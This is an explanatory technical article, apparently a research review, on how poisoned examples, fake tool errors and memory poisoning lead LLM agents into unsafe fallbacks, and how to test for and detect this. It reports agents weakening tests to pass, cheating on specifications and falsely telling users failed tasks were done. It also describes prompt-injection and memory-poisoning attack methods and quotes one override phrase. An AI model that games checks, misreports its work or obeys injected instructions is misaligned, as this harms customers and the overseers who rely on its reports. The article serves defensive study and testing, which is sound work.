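Two benchmarks test agents with fake errors, but both put instructions for the agent's next step in the error message. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, had malicious tools return an error with an instruction that the agent supposedly had to follow to get its result. The researchers then checked the agent's workspace to see whether it had taken the harmful action. The attack succeeded in 39.2% of cases on average across ten models, ranging from 1.3% for GPT-5 to 85.3% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

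When the malicious tool posed as the user instead of reporting an error, the average was 45.7%. The false error therefore worked no better than another false pretext, and much of the effect probably came from the instruction itself.

In *Risky-Bench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on food delivery, in-store services and travel booking. Some of their attacks used fake error messages to push the agent into an unsafe fallback, such as making an unrelated payment or asking the customer for card details. Others added deceptive instructions to a valid tool result. More than 80% of these attacks succeeded against the agents running on Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 in all three settings. The paper reports the two kinds of attack together, so the share of successes due to fake errors is unknown. With the safety rules added to the system prompt, the average attack success rate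 on the delivery tasks was still 45.3%.

Neither result measures how often an agent would follow a demonstrated fallback. GPT-5 resisted nearly all the false errors in MSB, perhaps because it recognised the commands in them as suspicious. A bare timeout contains no command, so GPT-5 could not recognise it as suspicious in the same way.

### Has anyone isolated the effect?

No published study appears to have planted an unsafe fallback in an example and compared how the agent behaves when the tool works and when it fails. The danger is inferred from separate findings that agents copy steps from examples and that they often drop protections when they recover from errors.

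Some of the best evidence that agents copy examples concerns a step they should take, which is checking their results. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents an earlier task as an example, then changed the tool without warning. Agents checked the stored result in 84% of runs when the example included that check, and in 17% when the researchers left it out. An example can evidently affect whether an agent checks its work as well as which call it makes. However, the changed tools accepted outdated calls without returning an error, so the experiment doesn't show how agents react to error messages.

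Developers already use examples and hints to guide how agents recover from failures. *PALADIN* (2025) describes a system that stores more than 55 examples of failures and recoveries. When a tool fails, the software finds the closest example and uses its recovery action to guide the agent. A poisoned example would be especially hard to notice because it would reach the agent only after a matching failure.

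*Bench2Robust* (2026) instead gives the agent estimates of how likely it is to recover from each type of error with each tool. These estimates make the agent more likely to retry, switch tools, verify and escalate during training. The software can also update them after each task, based on whether the agent recovered. If "recovered" means only that the agent finished the task, skipping a failed check will look like a good strategy.

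In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), software told agents when a tool had silently failed and listed possible substitutes. The agents switched to a listed substitute in 48.6% of 484 such events, retried in 14.0% and made no further tool call in 3.9%. The list probably influenced that choice, but these figures don't include a comparison without it.

The closest study to a demonstrated fallback involves no attacker. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a series of small repairs in which the program was correct but its test was out of date. Every attempt to edit the program returned "Permission denied", so the agents rightly updated the test. They also kept notes on what they had learned, often along the lines of "if a test disagrees with the frozen program, change the test".

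Liang and colleagues then gave the agents tasks in which that habit was wrong. In one set, the test was correct and the program had a broken safeguard, such as an access check that gave administrator rights to an unknown role. The notes led agents to weaken the tests that would have caught the fault. On a separate benchmark, where an agent can pass the tests only by violating the specification, notes from ten repairs raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but had hardly any effect on Claude Fable 5.

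The agents learned this response to a blocked action, and it spread to cases where it caused harm. But they had often turned their experience into an explicit rule, which is closer to an instruction than to a single example. The program was also frozen throughout, so the study can't show whether the habit would have stayed dormant if the agents had been able to edit the program.

The effect may be weaker in the refund shop. A strong model may already have learned not to pay when a policy check fails, and the near-immunity of Fable 5 suggests that some models don't overgeneralise easily. But "refund small amounts when the check is down" is a believable house rule, and agents rely on examples for such local conventions. The effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large, so it makes sense to measure it on the agent in question.

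### A test with four cells

To find out whether an example teaches an unsafe fallback, a developer can run the agent with and without the example, and with the tool working and failing. This gives four combinations, or cells. For the refund agent, the test could go as follows:

1. Write 50 refund requests and use the same ones in every cell. Some should come from customers who aren't owed a refund.
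2. Prepare two prompts. The suspect prompt contains the example with the timeout. The clean prompt replaces it with an example of similar length in which every tool works.
3. Run each prompt once with `check_refund` working, and once with software that intercepts the call and returns a timeout. Payments go to a test account.
4. Count the runs in which the agent calls `issue_refund` without having received an approval for that order.

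Replacing the example is better than deleting it, because even irrelevant text can change how an agent behaves. As a control, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) added typical response times to the tool descriptions in ToolPrivBench (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*). DeepSeek-v3.2's rate of choosing needlessly powerful tools rose from 18.6% to 30.7%, mostly because it gave up less often without calling any tool.

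In the same study, Parkinson and colleagues ran this kind of test with a helpful instruction in place of a harmful example. They told some agents to use the least powerful tool that would do the job, then ran the scenarios with and without temporary errors. The table shows how often two of the models chose a needlessly powerful tool.

| Model | Prompt | Tools work | First attempts fail |
|---|---|---|---|
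| Qwen3-8B | Default | 8.1% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | With instruction | 3.9% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Default | 6.1% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | With instruction | 0.4% | 21.3% |

For the larger model, the instruction made a difference of about 6 points when the tools worked and 42 points when they failed. A test with only working tools would have missed most of this effect. A third model, Llama-3.1-8B, chose powerful tools equally often whether or not the tools failed, so errors don't affect every agent this way.

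### The arithmetic

Suppose the refund agent's true rates of unapproved payment are as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | `check_refund` works | `check_refund` fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 1% | 12% |
| Suspect prompt | 2% | 71% |

The suspect example raises the rate by 59 points when the tool fails (from 12% to 71%) and by 1 point when it works (from 1% to 2%). The difference between those two increases is the part of the effect that depends on the failure:

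(71 − 12) − (2 − 1) = 58 points

This conclusion depends on every cell. Without the cell that combines the clean prompt with a failing tool, the developer might attribute all 71 points to the example, although the agent would have paid in 12% of cases anyway. The developer also needs the two cells where the tool works to tell whether the example teaches a fallback or teaches the agent to ignore the policy check altogether.

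A real test only estimates these rates. With 50 runs in a cell, the result has to be a multiple of 2%, so nobody could observe exactly 1% or 71%. A typical outcome might be 0, 6, 1 and 36 unapproved payments, or 0%, 12%, 2% and 72%, which also gives 58 points. Other samples would give somewhat different answers. If the runs are independent and n is the number in each cell, the standard error, which measures the typical size of that variation, is

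√[Σ p(1 − p) / n] = √[(0.0099 + 0.1056 + 0.0196 + 0.2059) / 50] ≈ 0.083

or about 8 points. A rough 95% interval around an estimate of 58 therefore runs from 42 to 74, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for the result.

This formula is unreliable for a single cell with a rate near zero. If the agent makes no unapproved payments in 50 runs, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were known exactly. The Wilson interval, which Parkinson and colleagues use for their rates, gives a more sensible range of 0% to about 7%. They also compare conditions scenario by scenario, counting only the scenarios where the outcome changed. The refund test could use the same comparison, since all four cells use the same requests.

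Weaker effects take many more runs to detect. If the suspect example raised the rate under failure from 12% to only 20%, a comparison with 50 runs per cell would have a standard error of about 7 points, nearly as large as the 8-point effect. The developer would need more than 300 runs in each of the two cells for an 80% chance of detecting it. Effects are also harder to find in an agent that already behaves badly, because the rate has less room to rise. In one of Ma and colleagues' conditions, DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection in 20 of 36 runs without any poisoned example, so a bad example could have added at most 44 points.

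### Why ordinary testing misses it

Most test suites use tools that work. Even a test against the live service may never reach the fallback. If `check_refund` fails in 0.5% of runs, the chance that 100 runs contain no failure is

0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

or 61%. The developer would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Seeing a failure isn't enough either, because the agent follows the bad fallback only 71% of the time. The chance that 100 runs include an unapproved payment after a timeout is about 30%.

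That payment could still be easy to dismiss. Over all runs, the suspect prompt would produce unapproved payments in 0.995 × 2% + 0.005 × 71%, or about 2.3%, of runs, compared with 1.1% for the clean prompt. In 100 runs, that is about two unapproved payments instead of one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but real outages tend to come in bursts. At the same average failure rate, bursts make a short test more likely to contain no failures at all. A shop with 10,000 refund requests a month would expect 50 timeouts, and the suspect example would raise the number of unapproved payments after them from about 6 to about 36. With bursts, most of those payments might happen in a single afternoon, and an attacker who can overload the policy check can choose when that happens.

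### Which errors to simulate

The test should start with the error in the suspect example. If the example shows a timeout, the test should produce a timeout from the same tool with similar wording. The developer can then try other errors to see which ones trigger the same behavior. An agent that has learned to pay after a timeout might also pay when `check_refund` returns a request-limit error, or when `find_order` fails.

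Errors that look alike can require different responses. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) therefore groups failures by where they happen and how to recover from them, rather than by error name. The refund agent should retry after a brief interruption, use `queue_for_review` during a long outage, and correct the call if the order number is wrong. A test with only brief interruptions would miss an agent that retries once or twice and then pays.

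Some models drop the protection more often after repeated failures. When Ma and colleagues increased the number of failures from one to three, the number of DeepSeek V4 Pro runs that dropped it rose from 7 to 16 to 20 out of 36. Qwen Plus showed no such trend, with counts of 13, 10 and 11. A test should therefore include both a single failure and a lasting one.

Tools can also fail silently, reporting success but returning something empty, cut off or corrupted. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), the difference between silent failures and signalled ones, such as a timeout, explained almost all the variation in how often models made up a value that the tool had not returned. An agent that receives an empty reply from `check_refund` might invent an approval, which is a different fault from a learned fallback but leads to the same payment. A test could produce silent failures using the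 method in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, a 2026 study of misleading refusals, where software replaces each tool's reply with one of four such failures before the agent sees it.

The wording of an openly reported failure may matter less. When Ma and colleagues described the failed protective step to agents as a failure, the agents dropped the protection in 43 of 143 runs. They dropped it in 44 of 143 runs when the step was described as incomplete, and in 48 of 142 when its status was described as unknown. These are averages, and individual models responded differently.

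The developer should also confirm that the agent encountered the error. In one of Ma and colleagues' conditions, Qwen Plus encountered the planned failure in only 11 of 36 runs and dropped the protection in all 11, which is 31% of all runs but 100% of those with a failure. Both figures are useful, but the comparison between prompts should use all the runs. A bad example might stop the agent from calling `check_refund` at all, and leaving out those runs would hide part of the harm.

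### Scoring a run that skips the check

A test that scores only completion will count a run as a success even if the agent pays the customer without the policy check. It may even rank a reckless agent above a careful one. In Parkinson and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, received three errors, and then stopped and reported the problem. It almost never misused a powerful tool, but with the default prompt it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios. Qwen3-30B-A3B completed 99.4% and used a powerful tool in 87.7%.

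Ma and colleagues avoid this by separately recording whether the agent completed the task, whether it lost a protection, and whether it completed the task with the protection in place. In their test of ARGUS, a safeguard for recovering agents, DeepSeek V4 Pro without the safeguard completed all 36 tasks when the protective service failed, but kept the protection in only 19.

For the refund agent, the main outcomes after a failed check would be:

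| What the agent does | Refund paid | Approval came first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries `check_refund`, gets an approval and pays | Yes | Yes | Safe and complete |
| Calls `queue_for_review` | No | No | Safe, with the case left to staff |
| Calls `issue_refund` | Yes | No | Unsafe fallback |
| Calls `issue_refund`, then gets an approval | Yes | No | Unsafe fallback |
| Pays nothing but tells the customer that the money is on its way | No | No | No unsafe payment, but a false report |

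The fourth row is unsafe because the approval came too late to prevent a wrong payment. Ma and colleagues apply the same rule to backups, since a copy made after the agent has changed the file doesn't protect the original. They accept a different tool if it gives the same protection in time. If the refund shop had a second, equally reliable way to check its policy, an agent that used it would pass.

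An unapproved payment should count as unsafe even if the customer turns out to be owed the money, because the agent couldn't have known that. The developer can separately record how many payments went to customers who weren't owed anything, to roughly estimate the cost.

The score should come from the payment records, because agents are unreliable at reporting their own failures. When Xu and colleagues changed a tool without warning but kept its documentation complete, agents with out-of-date experience told the user the task was done in 347 of 348 failed runs. A refund agent that has skipped the check will probably report truthfully that it has paid the refund, and the customer has no reason to complain.

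## How can poisoned examples be found?

The refund shop can't rely on customers to report wrong refunds, so it has to look for the bad example itself. It can check examples before the agent uses them, or trace a suspicious tool call back to the example that caused it.

The catch rate (the share of poisoned items flagged) and the false-alarm rate (the share of clean items flagged) describe how well any check works. Neither means much alone, since a check that flags every item has a catch rate of 100%.

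### Scanning code and configuration

Static analysis examines code without running it, usually by searching for known dangerous patterns, such as a command that sends a password file to an outside address. Qu and colleagues ran one scanner, SkillScan, on their 1,070 poisoned skills, and it caught 90.7%. Of the 99 skills it missed, 27 (2.5% of all the poisoned skills) also got past the model's own refusals. The researchers report no results for clean skills, so the scanner's false-alarm rate is unknown.

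Tests of SkillGate by Yang, Fu and colleagues show that this gap matters. SkillGate searches each skill for 530 patterns, then sends the matching passages to a model, GPT-5.4 mini, which makes the decision. The researchers tested it on 1,500 real benign skills and 150 handmade malicious ones, and compared it with two existing scanners, ClawVet and Cisco's SkillScanner (a different tool from SkillScan).

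| Method | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SkillGate's patterns alone | 90.0% | 27.1% |
| SkillGate's patterns, then the model | 76.9% | 1.1% |
| The model reading every file in full | 80.4% | 1.8% |
| ClawVet | 89.3% | 50.4% |
| SkillScanner, warnings of medium severity or higher | 47.3% | 17.4% |
| SkillScanner with a model | 18.0% | 0.7% |

In Qu and colleagues' test, the patterns alone had about the same catch rate as the scanner, but they flagged more than a quarter of the benign skills. Ordinary documentation often contains text that looks suspicious out of context. Most of SkillGate's remaining false alarms came from code samples containing base64 text, which is binary data written as letters and digits. The number of false alarms also varied from 7 to 24 across three runs on the same files, because the model didn't always give the same answer.

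All these scanners look for dangerous operations, and a demonstration that gives "damaged" as the reason for returning an unwanted lamp contains none. If a file matches no pattern, SkillGate approves it without showing it to the model, as happened with 67% of the files. It would probably approve this demonstration the same way.

The refund shop could write its own rules, such as one that flags any example in which `issue_refund` runs before `check_refund` has approved that order. This would catch a skipped check, a check that comes too late and a payment after a timeout. It wouldn't catch the wrong reason code, because the calls are in the right order and the approval is real.

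### Filtering unusual text

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words), it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Fluent text scores low and gibberish scores high, so a filter can reject anything above a chosen threshold.

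Filtering out records with high perplexity works against attacks that rely on strings of odd tokens. In the MemMorph study, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues rejected any record with a higher perplexity than 95% of the clean records. One odd-token attack then succeeded in only 12.4% of tasks. The MemMorph attack, whose planted records read like ordinary notes, still succeeded in 65.8% of tasks, compared with 78.6% without a defence. The filter wrongly rejected 4.7% of the clean records.

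Two other studies had worse results. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (Song, Dai and Tao, 2026) set a threshold that should have flagged about 1% of clean tool descriptions, but the filter flagged no descriptions, clean or poisoned. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on poisoned memories in Agent Security Bench and found high error rates at all of them. They point out that a planted plan may be one simple step, which is no harder to predict than a normal plan with several steps.

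The method is especially poorly suited to finding wrong arguments. "Damaged" is a very common word in refund requests, so an example that wrongly gives it as the reason could have lower perplexity than a correct example with a rarer reason.

Some filters look for other kinds of unusual memories. *MemPoison* (2026) tested one that screens for novelty. With this filter, poisoned memories still steered the agent towards the attacker's answer in 43.4% of cases, compared with 54.7% to 66.9% for ten agents without a defence. Memory sanitisation, a separate method, lowered the rate to 27.3%, but it ranged from 8.4% to 37.0% across the benchmark's three levels.

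### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns to tell poisoned text from clean text by training on labelled samples of both. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained a small one on safe and harmful prompts, leaving out the attacks they planned to test. It wrongly rejected 3.9% of clean records, and MemMorph still succeeded in 69.8% of tasks, so the classifier helped even less than the perplexity filter.

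*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that retraining or adapting prompt-injection detectors for poisoned memories did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. All four detectors in the study caught attacks with a strong signal much more often than those with a weak one. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to look for injected instructions, caught 84.4% of the strong-signal attacks and 42.5% of the weak-signal ones. A demonstration with one wrong but plausible argument presumably has a weak signal.

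Another type of classifier, a probe, uses a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes a text. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), probes trained on only 125 documents reached an AUROC above 0.95 at recognising attempts to plant false memories. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a random poisoned document a higher score than a random clean one. The result is promising, but AUROC doesn't measure how many false alarms a particular threshold would cause. Also, developers who use a commercial model through an API usually can't access its activations.

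### Review by another model

A second language model can consider what a record means as well as how it is worded. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini read each record before the software stored it and judge whether it was designed to influence the choice of tool. This was the best of their three defences, but the MemMorph attack still succeeded in 54.9% of tasks. GPT-4o mini also wrongly rejected 4.3% of clean records. The true false-alarm rates for all three defences may be higher than reported, because the researchers tuned them on the same 300 clean records they used to count false alarms.

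The 54.9% also doesn't measure the share of poisoned records that the auditor missed, because just one of the three planted records may be enough to change the agent's choice. At least one planted record still reached the agent in 72.3% of tasks.

Results from other tests of model reviewers vary enormously:

- In *MEMSAD* (2026), GPT-4o mini caught every poisoned entry in an artificial set. The entries contained blatant commands, such as an order to override all safety checks, so the score says little about subtler ones.
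- In Agent Security Bench, model reviewers missed 66% of poisoned memories and flagged 20% of clean ones. Flagging memories at random, at the same rate of 20%, would have caught 20% of the poisoned ones, so a catch rate of 34% is only modestly better than chance.
- In the test by Song and colleagues, the model Qwen3-8B caught every poisoned tool description but also flagged 91.3% of the clean ones. PromptArmor flagged only 1.6% of the clean ones but missed 60.7% of the poisoned ones.

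Asking a model for a score instead of a verdict doesn't reliably separate poisoned memories from benign ones. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, gave each candidate memory a trust score between 0 and 1, based partly on a model's judgement of whether the agent's output was safe, relevant and correct. With GPT-4o mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including benign ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. Every accepted memory had a perfect score, so raising the threshold could not have filtered out only the poisoned ones.

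Using several models may help if they make different mistakes. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, three models in Claude Code each produced or ran harmful code for 13% to 21% of the poisoned skills, but only about 1.6% of the skills got past all three. A developer could therefore block any skill that at least one of the three models refuses. However, about 17 skills got past all three, compared with the five or so expected if the models' failures were independent, which suggests that the models tend to miss some of the same attacks. Blocking a skill after any single refusal would also combine the three models' false alarms, which the experiment couldn't measure because it included no clean skills.

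Models that review content for poisoning can also block harmless content from ordinary users. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran four memory defences on traffic that contained no attacks. A model that looked for anomalies blocked 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%). Another model, which screened memories as the agent retrieved them, dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. In a blind audit of 50 dropped memories, only two had content that justified dropping them.

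Neither model noticeably lowered the agent's accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of a few points. Mistaken rejections may therefore be tolerable in a large memory store with many overlapping entries. They would matter more in the refund shop if the reviewer removed the only example of an unusual case.

### Checking where an example came from

Provenance checks examine an example's history rather than its content. They cover who wrote the example, who could have changed it, and whether it has changed since someone approved it. They can detect a usage example that a tool's publisher altered after installation, or a record that another program wrote into the agent's memory.

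Signature checks can't detect an honest mistake by an authorised developer. They also can't detect a bad run that the agent recorded normally after a customer misled it, as in the MINJA attack, because the agent's signature on that record would be genuine.

Even so, provenance records are useful once the shop has found one bad example. If each saved run includes the customer's account number, the shop can find every other run that the same customer influenced. If the system has turned several runs into a general rule, the shop needs a list of those runs stored with the rule to trace it back to them.

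Bhowmik's test also included a provenance check, which raised no false alarms and used no extra tokens. The traffic contained no attacks, so the test did not measure whether the check can detect them.

### Comparing a tool's description with its code

A tool description with ordinary wording can still be suspicious if it doesn't match what the tool does. Song and colleagues use a model to look for such mismatches. The model summarises the tool's code, compares the summary with the description, and flags the tool if the description includes a request for an action that the code doesn't support.

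The method was tested on 377 poisoned tools and 126 clean ones. Using Qwen3-14B, it classified 93.8% of the tools correctly, missed 3.5% of the poisoned ones and flagged 12.7% of the clean ones. (The counts in the error analysis give slightly different error rates, 4.2% and 11.9%.) Nearly all the false alarms involved tools whose code only simulated a result and so did less than described.

The results depended heavily on the model. Phi-4 missed slightly more poisoned tools than Qwen3-14B but flagged 31.0% of the clean ones. Vicuna-7B, an older model, missed 98.1% of the poisoned tools, partly because some tools didn't fit into its context.

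The method needs the source code, which the operator of a remote MCP server may not provide. It also checks only whether a tool's description matches its code, so it would approve a harmful tool that is described accurately. The descriptions in the test contained injected commands and did not include misleading examples. A sample call to `check_refund` with the reason "damaged" would pass the comparison because the code accepts that reason.

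### Starting from a suspicious action

When the shop discovers a wrong refund, the agent's log is the natural place to look for the cause. The log can show that a payment had no approval, or that the agent gave "damaged" as the reason although the customer complained only about the colour.

Poisoned examples are harder to find with automatic detectors that look for suspicious sequences in the log. A detector might flag every run in which the agent retrieves an old case and then pays a customer, but the agent also does this when it works correctly. Some software also adds examples to the prompt without a tool call, so the log may not show that the agent received any. The shop should therefore record which examples were in the context of each run.

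With that record, it can use a removal test: run the same task again without one of the examples and see whether the agent's action changes. *CausalArmor* (2026), a defence against indirect prompt injection, expresses the idea as a formula. For a context C, a part X of that context and an action Y,

Δ_X(Y; C) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C \ X),

where C \ X is the context without X. A large positive value means that X made the action much more likely, and a value near zero means that X made little difference.

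Suppose the agent recorded an unwanted lamp as damaged, with five examples in its context. The shop could investigate as follows:

1. Restore the original request, the five examples and the tool results, and use simulated tools so that no money moves.
2. Run the task 20 times with all five examples, and count how often the agent gives "damaged" as the reason.
3. Remove one example, run the task 20 times again, and repeat this for each of the other four.
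4. Compare the counts.

This takes 120 runs. If the agent writes "damaged" in 16 of 20 runs with all the examples but in 2 of 20 without the fourth, that example's estimated effect is log(0.8 / 0.1), or about 2.1. A staff member should then read the example.

The test measures how much an example influences the agent's calls, but good examples influence them too. For instance, removing the example that teaches the shop's date format would also change the calls. Someone still has to judge whether the example made the action worse.

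*CausalArmor* found that, on the benchmark AgentDojo, sensitive actions depended mainly on the user's request in normal runs and mainly on untrusted text in runs with injected commands. This sign of an attack may be weaker for a poisoned refund example, because the customer did ask for a refund.

*AttriGuard* (2026) automates a similar test. It runs the agent again with a weakened version of the outside content and checks whether the agent makes the same tool call. On GPT-4.1 mini, this stopped every attack of the type tested, and the agent completed 70.6% of its tasks when there was no attack. With milder weakening, the agent completed 76.5% of tasks, but 12.2% of attacks succeeded. When the two calls had to match exactly, the agent completed only 64.7% of tasks without an attack, because an agent may harmlessly vary its arguments between runs. The refund shop should therefore compare the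 reason code instead of the whole call.

*AttriGuard* deals with injected commands. The removal test is better suited to investigation than to automatic blocking, because blocking every call that depends on an example would make the examples useless.

When the shop removes the suspect example, the memory software may fill the gap with the next-best match. The test would then compare the suspect example with its replacement rather than with nothing, so the shop should hold the other examples fixed. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) raises a related problem with tests that remove tools, since they assume the rest of the agent's environment stays the same. The rerun must also recreate the conditions of the original run. For example, if the suspect example shows a payment after a timeout, `check_refund` has to time out in every run, as in the four-cell failure test.

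### When bad examples support each other

Removing one example at a time can fail to identify the poisoned ones when several show the same mistake. Suppose two of five examples show unwanted items recorded as damaged. If only one is removed, the agent may still copy the mistake from the other.

| Examples removed | Chance that the agent gives "damaged" | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | – |
| First bad example | 78% | 0.03 |
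| Second bad example | 78% | 0.03 |
| Both bad examples | 10% | 2.08 |

If two examples can each cause the same mistake, removing only one at a time makes both look harmless, because the remaining one still causes the mistake. Groups of examples like this can come from an attack like MemMorph or from an agent that saves its own mistakes.

Testing every combination of examples quickly becomes impractical, since five examples have 31 non-empty combinations and 20 have more than a million. Removing examples in groups by source, such as all those from one skill, author or customer account, is more practical. If removing a group changes the agent's action, the shop can split the group to find the examples responsible. If the source is unknown or doubtful, the shop can group examples by what they teach and, for example, remove all those that use the reason "damaged".

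Removing a large group of examples can itself change the agent's behaviour, so the shop should also try removing an equally large group of trusted examples for comparison.

The shop can also reverse the test by starting with a trusted set and adding one suspect example at a time. This would expose both bad examples in the table if each can change the agent's behavior on its own, but it would miss examples that work only in combination.

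### How many flags are right?

Even a detector with good catch and false-alarm rates can produce mostly false alarms when poisoned examples are rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 stored examples, of which 10 are poisoned. Its detector catches 90% of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. The expected numbers are:

- Correct flags: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200
- Total flags: about 209

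Only 9 of the 209 flagged examples, or about 1 in 23, are poisoned, and one poisoned example remains unflagged. Reviewing all the flagged examples would take about 35 hours at ten minutes each. Reviewing them is still far better than reading examples at random, since only 1 in 1,000 of all examples is poisoned.

The table applies some of the measured rates to the same invented collection to show how false alarms affect the workload. It doesn't rank the methods, because the studies tested different attacks on different kinds of text.

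| Detector | Caught | False-alarm rate | Total flags | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detector | 90% | 2% | 209 | 9 |
| SkillGate's patterns alone | 90% | 27.1% | about 2,700 | 9 |
| SkillGate's patterns, then the model | 76.9% | 1.1% | about 120 | 8 |
| Model reviewers in Agent Security Bench | 34% | 20% | about 2,000 | 3 |
| Song and colleagues' comparison with code | 96.5% | 12.7% | about 1,280 | 10 |

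A reviewer who has dismissed 20 false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next flag, particularly if the only fault is a wrong but plausible reason code. The company could make the job easier by showing reviewers the customer's request next to the call, and by giving them examples that involve payments or private data first. When a reviewer confirms that an example is bad, they should check the other examples from the same source, including those the detector didn't flag.

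A second check can also shorten the list. If it has the same rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, about 8 of the 9 poisoned examples and 4 of the 200 clean ones would remain. Two-thirds of the flagged examples would then be poisoned, but the company would have missed two of the ten poisoned examples instead of one. A second check that looks for the same signs as the first would help less, because the two would tend to raise the same false alarms.

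The company could also set aside all 209 flagged examples without reviewing them. It would lose only 2% of its clean examples, which may be better than spending 35 hours on review. But a detector may tend to flag unusual examples, which the agent may need for rare cases. It could therefore make sense to set aside flagged examples of routine refunds that hundreds of other examples cover, and have a person review any that have no close substitute.

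The company also can't tell from the number of flags whether it has ten poisoned examples or none. A collection with no poisoned examples would produce about 200 flags, and chance alone would typically move that figure by about 14 in either direction. Ten poisoned examples would raise the total to only about 209, which is well within that range.

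## What limits the harm when a poisoned example is not found?

A company that misses a poisoned example can still control which examples enter the agent's context and which tool calls its software carries out, and it needs to do both. The model may follow the poisoned example instead of a rule written in the prompt, but a rule in the payment software applies regardless of what the context contains.

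### Deciding which examples the agent sees

Version control is the simplest safeguard for examples that people write. The shop keeps its demonstrations alongside its code, where software records who changed what and when, and a colleague has to approve each change. The shop can also save a copy of an outside skill or tool description and load that copy instead of the publisher's latest version. If the publisher later swaps in a bad example, it won't affect the shop until someone there accepts the update. If staff find a bad example, they can restore the previous version and look up the refunds that the agent handled while it was in use. But a reviewer can approve a mistake, and a saved copy keeps any fault that was there when the shop saved it.

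An agent's own runs accumulate too quickly for this kind of review, but keeping each user's runs separate limits how far a bad one can spread. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude tie each stored memory to one account. Mem0, a memory service for agents, keeps everyone's memories in the same database but filters each search by user. Either arrangement would prevent the MINJA attack from reaching other users, because the attacker's false runs would be retrieved only for the attacker's own requests.

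Separate stores don't fully protect the refund shop, where the attacker profits from their own requests. A customer who has persuaded the agent that an unwanted lamp counts as damaged can come back with a rug, and the agent will find the lamp refund among the examples in that customer's store. Separate stores also remove much of the benefit of memory, since few customers return enough items to build up useful examples. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents that shared experience between users did better than agents limited to each user's own history, on all four models tested. Sharing helped most when a user had little relevant experience.

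The shop could compromise by sharing only the runs that staff have approved. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how much such selection matters by comparing a fixed set of examples with three ways of adding new runs, mostly using GPT-4o mini. The strict method kept a run only if its result matched the known answer, as a stand-in for careful human review.

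| Agent | Fixed examples | Stores every run | Stores runs a model approves | Stores runs that match the known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | 16.9% | 13.0% | 31.4% | 38.9% |
| Driving | 40.5% | 32.5% | 37.0% | 50.9% |
| Network security | 60.3% | 60.0% | 60.7% | 63.3% |

Storing every run was the worst choice for all three agents, although it hardly mattered for the network agent. No attacker was involved, so the harm came from the agents copying their own mistakes. Having a model approve runs before they were stored helped the medical agent a lot, but the driving agent still did worse than with no new runs.

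### What a signature proves

Srivastava and He suggest signed memory records as a defence against their MemoryGraft attack, in which a document makes the agent write poisoned records into its own memory. Their scheme works as follows:

1. The agent completes a run, and its environment confirms that the run succeeded.
2. Trusted software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the request q and the run R. It signs the hash with a private key: σ = Sign(H(q ‖ R), K), where ‖ joins the two texts.
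3. The software stores the signature σ with the run.
4. When a later search finds the run, the software checks the signature and discards the run if the signature is missing or wrong.

The attacker can't forge valid signatures in a document because they don't have the key. This assumes that code from the document can't use the signing software to sign its own records.

Srivastava and He didn't test the scheme, but Sharma (2026) tested a similar one in *SMSR*, on an agent that answers questions about company policy. Without signatures, false records written directly into the memory made the agent give the attacker's answer in 93% to 100% of scenarios. Checking signatures reduced this to zero. But when a legitimate user got false records stored through normal use, the software signed them, and the attack again succeeded in 93% to 100% of scenarios.

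The record of the refund agent's lamp run would also get a valid signature. The signature proves who wrote the record but not that the lamp was damaged. If the agent copies a poisoned example and the run appears to succeed, the software will sign the copy as well.

Sharma adds a second layer of protection against records that are signed but false. The software finds the 20 closest records, draws five at random, and has the agent answer from those. It does this five times and takes the majority verdict. A single poisoned record among 20 appears in a quarter of the draws, so it seldom affects three of the five answers, and the attack succeeded in 8.0% of trials. With three poisoned records among 13, the attack succeeded in 92.7%. If the agent kept copying a mistake, the refund shop would soon have several bad records too. The vote also relies on a model to label each answer as correct, malicious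 or neither, and that model would need to know the shop's refund policy well.

Signatures can also hide where an idea came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes an agent that reads a web page and saves a note in its own words. The note then looks like the agent's own memory. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) addresses this by recording which earlier entries influenced each new one, so that distrust of a source carries over to what the agent derived from it. With such a record, the shop could find every refund that relied on a bad rule.

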